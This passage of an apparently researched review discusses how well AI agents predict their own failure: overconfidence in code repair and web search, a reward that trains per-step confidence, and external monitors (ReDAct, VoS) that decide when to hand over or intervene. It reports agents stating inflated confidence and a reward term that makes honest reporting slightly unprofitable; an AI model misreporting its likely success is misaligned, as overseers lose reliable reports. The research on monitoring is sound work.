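| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident. It succeeded on 22% of the tasks but predicted 77% success when reviewing its finished repairs. Its average estimate before starting work was 99%.

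Estimates of success fell during the work, but Claude's fell more on repairs that succeeded (46 points) than on repairs that failed (38 points), so the drop is poor evidence that it was noticing trouble. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 by the halfway point only because its average estimate was passing close to the true success rate. Over the same stretch, its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, almost chance.

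Seeing the finished repair didn't help the models predict failure much either. For all three, AUROC was slightly lower after the repair than before it (0.55 against 0.64 for Claude), although with 100 tasks these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer more confident. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad patches by nearly the same amount, so a developer could get about the same effect by subtracting a fixed amount from the original estimates.

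Agents were also overconfident in search tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on two benchmarks of hard web searches and one of expert questions. The agents could search and read pages, and they stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, their mean confidence was 77%, but 31% of the runs eventually succeeded.

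Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of about 0.60 at that point, and no other signal, including perplexity and entropy computed from token probabilities, did better. Even 90% of the way through, every signal was below 0.70. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence jumped to 0.85. Once the agents had an answer, they could often tell whether it was good or bad, although they were still overconfident on average.

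An alarm set at the halfway point shows what an AUROC of 0.60 means in practice. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% catches 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs fail, compared with 62% of all runs. The alarm goes off almost every time. (A working monitor would do worse still, because it can't know when a run is halfway through.)

Li, Yu and colleagues think the cause is that agents keep changing their approach. On BrowseComp, one of the search benchmarks, they detected at least one change in 87% of runs and an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a search it later abandons does little to predict whether its final answer will be correct. Confidence was almost uncorrelated with the outcome in the five steps before the last change, and the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 in the five steps after it. This fits their explanation, but steps after the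 last change are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway.

Early warnings worked better on tasks where actions have lasting effects. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three of the models had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Kaddour and colleagues found halfway values of 0.51 to 0.64 for software repair, so early warnings aren't necessarily useful on every kind of coding task. They took their estimates from a separate reviewer, not the agent doing the work, which may partly explain the difference.

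For search, Li, Yu and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is below 90%, with a note that its earlier answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, this gave higher accuracy than making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped during the run. The method required no training. It suits web searches because a failed search only wastes time, whereas restarting an agent doesn't undo an action such as sending a wrong payment.

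### Rewarding confidence by how the episode ends

Training might bring the useful signal forward. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied the idea behind RLCR to whole episodes. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, and trained it with LoRA as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step it writes an action, then a tag with a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the episode will succeed.
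2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and every step in the attempt receives that label.
3. A step with confidence c, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, earns 1 − (c − Y)², plus 0.2 if the tag is readable.
4. The step's advantage has two parts. One is the attempt's outcome minus the group's success rate, and the other is the step's reward minus the group's average reward.

Ignoring the group averages, a step in a successful attempt earns 2c more than a step with the same confidence in a failed attempt, so the agent can't gain by failing on purpose.

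Every version of the reward that Hathidara tested on the live agent also had an extra term. The simplest added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), a bonus for staying away from 0 and 1. This makes honest reporting slightly unprofitable. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest when

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4,

so a step with a 5.7% chance should carry a stated confidence of 18%. Steps from successful attempts made up 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps, and after training with this bonus the average stated confidence was 16%. The bonus may explain much of the remaining overconfidence. It can't be the whole story, because in the first three steps the average was 19%, close to the true success rate of about 20%.

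### Separating foresight from easy tasks and long runs

A single AUROC can make this kind of confidence look better than it is. ALFWorld attempts end when the agent succeeds, so failed attempts run longer and supply most of the late steps. A rule that uses only the step number, giving later steps lower scores, reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the untrained agent's steps, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own confidence. The rule also beat the confidence of every trained version when all steps were counted. In a similar check on four models, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat the step number.

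Hathidara's first control uses only the first three steps, where the step number is useless and the rule scores 0.50. The second removes the effect of task difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and in the strictest version only at the same step number. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard one, and always states 80% on the first and 20% on the second. Its AUROC is 0.83 across all twelve attempts but 0.50 within either task, because it states the same confidence for that task's successes and failures.

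The next table shows results on ALFWorld tasks not used in training. The second row is a control rewarded for completing tasks and writing a readable tag, but not for accurate confidence. "Dispersion" is a bonus for confidence that differs from the group's average, and the balanced versions give successes and failures equal total weight.

| Training | Tasks completed | ECE, all steps | AUROC, first three steps | AUROC within a task, first three steps |
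|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Tag only | 18.8% | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Brier, bonus for middle values | 19.4% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Balanced Brier, same bonus | 19.7% | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Brier, dispersion | 18.9% | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Balanced Brier, dispersion | 20.3% | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The large fall in ECE is the least impressive result in this table, because the agent could achieve it by learning that it usually fails. As Hathidara notes, a constant forecast equal to the share of steps in successful attempts would have an ECE of about zero. Its Brier score would be between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version, and the trained agents' Brier scores over all steps were in the same range.

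The rise in early AUROC is better evidence of learning, and nearly all of it comes from recognising hard tasks. Before training, in a small test that always used the agent's most likely output, the agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task. After training, its first-step confidence, stated before it had seen the result of any action, had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70. Among attempts at the same task, first-step confidence still distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

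Hathidara chose the within-task measure for the first three steps as the main test in advance, and no version passed it. The small rises in the last column disappear in the paired comparison, which uses only tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training. Only 7 to 13 tasks qualified, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

The training signal favours learning about tasks over learning about individual attempts. When all six attempts at a task fail, the confidence reward still pushes confidence down at every step. When only some succeed, the agent has to find an early difference between attempts that began in the same place, and there may not be one.

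### Results beyond one environment

Hathidara also trained agents offline, on recorded episodes from ALFWorld, from text-based games in TextWorld and from WebShop, a simulated online store. The headline results come from this training, which raised AUROC on new recordings from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79–0.86. With those two factors removed, the trained confidence still scored 0.63 on ALFWorld, 0.68 on TextWorld and 0.81 on WebShop, while the untrained confidence was near chance, so the two factors don't explain all of the gain. The WebShop result is the least reliable, because its test data contained only about 20 steps from successful episodes.

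The paper tests "transfer" to TextWorld by training a new agent there, which shows whether the recipe works in a second environment, not whether the skill carries over. The share of tasks completed rose from 15% to 26%, and AUROC within a task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. Hathidara couldn't attribute this to the calibration reward, because a control trained without it did about as well at a comparable point in training. With live training on WebShop, the agent completed fewer than 2% of tasks, too few to measure anything. A 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld improved by 0.03, but the margin of error included zero. Each live experiment was a single training run.

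### Would the agent stop at the right time?

The agents in these tests could not stop or hand over a task. Hathidara calculated afterwards what would have happened if a controller had used the agents' confidence to decide whether they should continue. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it. Training would therefore help a controller that lets an agent continue only when its confidence is highest.

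Training made no difference when confidence was used to choose which tasks to attempt. If a controller selected only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the untrained agent would complete 36.2% of them and the trained agents 34.9% to 36.2%. This test left little room for improvement because the overall success rate was 20.1%, so even a perfect ranking would yield only 40.2% in the selected half. A test with a stricter cut-off, or with tasks that the agent completes about half the time, would be more informative.

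Hathidara's reward improved the agent's confidence estimates, but Hathidara did not test whether the agent would choose to stop. Training an agent directly to make that choice requires a reward for stopping. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Pan and colleagues that rewards an agent for abstaining on runs that would have failed and penalizes it for abstaining on runs that would have succeeded. Hathidara's reward included nothing comparable, and the previous section gives good reason to doubt that an agent with better estimates would use them unprompted.

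### Deferring by a rule outside the agent

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) avoids that problem by having a program, rather than the model, decide when to defer. The method trains neither of its two models. A cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and the program computes the perplexity of the action's tokens, which is high when the model gave them low probability. If the perplexity exceeds a threshold, a more expensive model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

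Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on 100 practice episodes so that the expensive model would step in about five times per episode. They used the perplexity of the action rather than that of the reasoning because it better predicted whether GPT-5.2 had labelled a step as sensible. On 2,411 labelled steps, the AUROC was 0.68 for the action and 0.62 for the reasoning.

In ALFWorld, passing about 15% of steps to GPT-5.2 raised Qwen3-80B's success rate from 68.3% to 80.8%, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. When Qwen3-480B was the expensive model instead, the whole test cost $15.39, compared with $52.44 for Qwen3-480B alone and $9.22 for the cheap model alone.

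However, passing randomly chosen steps to GPT-5.2 raised the success rate to 77.0%. About 70% of the gain therefore came from using a second model at all, and the rest from choosing when to use it. The advantage of perplexity over random choice was small compared with the margin of error for any one pair of models, but it appeared in every combination that Piatrashyn and colleagues tested.

The rule also tends to trigger handovers late. In ALFWorld, they clustered towards the end of episodes, because the cheap model grew less certain the longer it pursued a bad course of action. A late handover is tolerable when the stronger model can still find the missing object, but the rule would be a poor safeguard for an agent that makes its serious mistakes early.

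### Learning where help works

A monitor that detects failing runs may still intervene at the wrong moment. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of intervening at different steps in 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. They returned to every step except the last, gave the agent one of four kinds of help, and let it continue to the end. The help was a prompt to reflect, a critic's correction, an action from a stronger model, or advice based on common past failures. They used the resulting endings, about 82,000 in total, to measure how much each intervention changed the score.

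On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, uncertainty measures separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but they gave little indication of which step to give advice at. Within a failed run, the best of 14 measures had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of advice at each step. The measures that were best at detecting failure were not the best at finding the right step. Locating the agent's first error didn't identify the right step either, because in runs that help could rescue, that error usually came in the last third, while help was most useful in the middle.

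When given at a random step in successful AppWorld runs, all four kinds of help lowered the average score, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li, Duan and colleagues used the alternative endings to train a monitor, VoS (Value of Steering), and left the acting model unchanged. The monitor takes all 14 uncertainty measures as input and estimates how much advice would raise the score at each step. It intervenes when the estimate passes a threshold, which they set to limit the share of successful runs the monitor disturbs. The table gives each benchmark's own score, in per cent, with the monitor active during the run. The third column uses the perplexity trigger from ReDAct.

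| Benchmark and agent | No help | ReDAct's trigger | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

VoS gained 7.8 points on average, counting a second version that rolls back finished runs. The monitor's choice of when to help contributed more to the gain in some settings than in others. For Qwen in ALFWorld, helping once in every run already gave 69.0%, and choosing when to help added only about two points. On AppWorld, helping Qwen in every run lowered its score by 9.9 points, while choosing when to help raised it slightly.

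Li, Duan and colleagues retrained the monitor to predict whether a run would fail, instead of how much it would improve with help. For Gemma on AppWorld, this cut the gain from rolling back finished runs from 4.4 points to 0.3. The gain from intervening during the run fell less, from 4.6 points to 3.5. Even a good estimate of failure can therefore differ widely from an estimate of what help would achieve, so it is only a partial substitute.

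VoS needs a separate set of alternative endings for each benchmark, agent and kind of help. A developer can collect them in a simulator, where every step can be replayed, but a real task such as a customer's refund can't be rerun from the middle. The experiments also measure help from another program, which takes a few more steps. Asking a person would take up their time, so the agent would need a stronger reason to interrupt.

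### The test that would settle the transfer question

None of these experiments trains a model to be calibrated or to abstain on questions and then measures when it defers as an agent. Hathidara trained and tested in the same environment, and the monitors from Li, Duan and colleagues and from Piatrashyn and colleagues do not change the acting model. RLCR's tests did not go beyond question answering, and the evidence that question-asking transfers is more about what to ask than when to hand over.

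A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same questions for the same number of steps. One copy would receive a right-or-wrong reward, one a Brier-score reward, and one a reward that penalizes errors more than "I don't know". An untrained copy and a copy trained only to write confidence in the required format would serve as controls. The training would include no agent tasks.

The researchers would then put every copy into the same agent environment and proceed in three stages:

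1. The agents state their confidence at each step but have no way to defer. This shows whether calibration carried over, provided the analysis controls for task difficulty and step number as Hathidara's did.
2. The agents attempt the same tasks with a tool for handing over, at several stated costs for a handover and for a failure. This shows whether they use their confidence.
3. A program replays each run from several points, including any handover, once with help and once without. This shows whether deferring there was worth its cost.

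A further comparison would test whether an agent that makes poor handover decisions has inaccurate confidence or fails to act on accurate confidence. An outside program could decide when to hand over based on the agent's stated confidence, using a threshold fitted on other tasks. If the program made good decisions with the Brier-trained copy's confidence but the copy itself did not, calibration would have transferred from questions to the environment without the copy using it to decide well. If both did badly, training on questions would have been no substitute for training in the environment. If the copy trained to abstain handed over more often, but the increase was the same for tasks it could have finished as for tasks it could not, it would have learned to decline more often without getting better at judging when to do so.

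Comparing attempts within a task requires both successes and failures. In Hathidara's test of the untrained agent, only 20 of 128 tasks had both, so finding 200 such tasks at that rate would take about 1,300. Choosing tasks that the starting model completes about half the time would take far fewer. Some tasks should also include an irreversible action, with its time recorded, so that a handover just after it counts as a failure.

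The existing results suggest that any transfer from answering questions to multi-step tasks would be partial. RLCR's confidence changed too little even between sets of questions of different difficulty, so its average confidence would probably not match the success rate of an agent that fails most of its tasks. Its ranking of answers by confidence held up better, and a threshold fitted on a few hundred finished runs could make use of that ranking. It is harder to guess whether the ranking would be useful by the third step of a task, when there is still time to act on it, because answering questions gives a model no practice at judging work it has barely begun.
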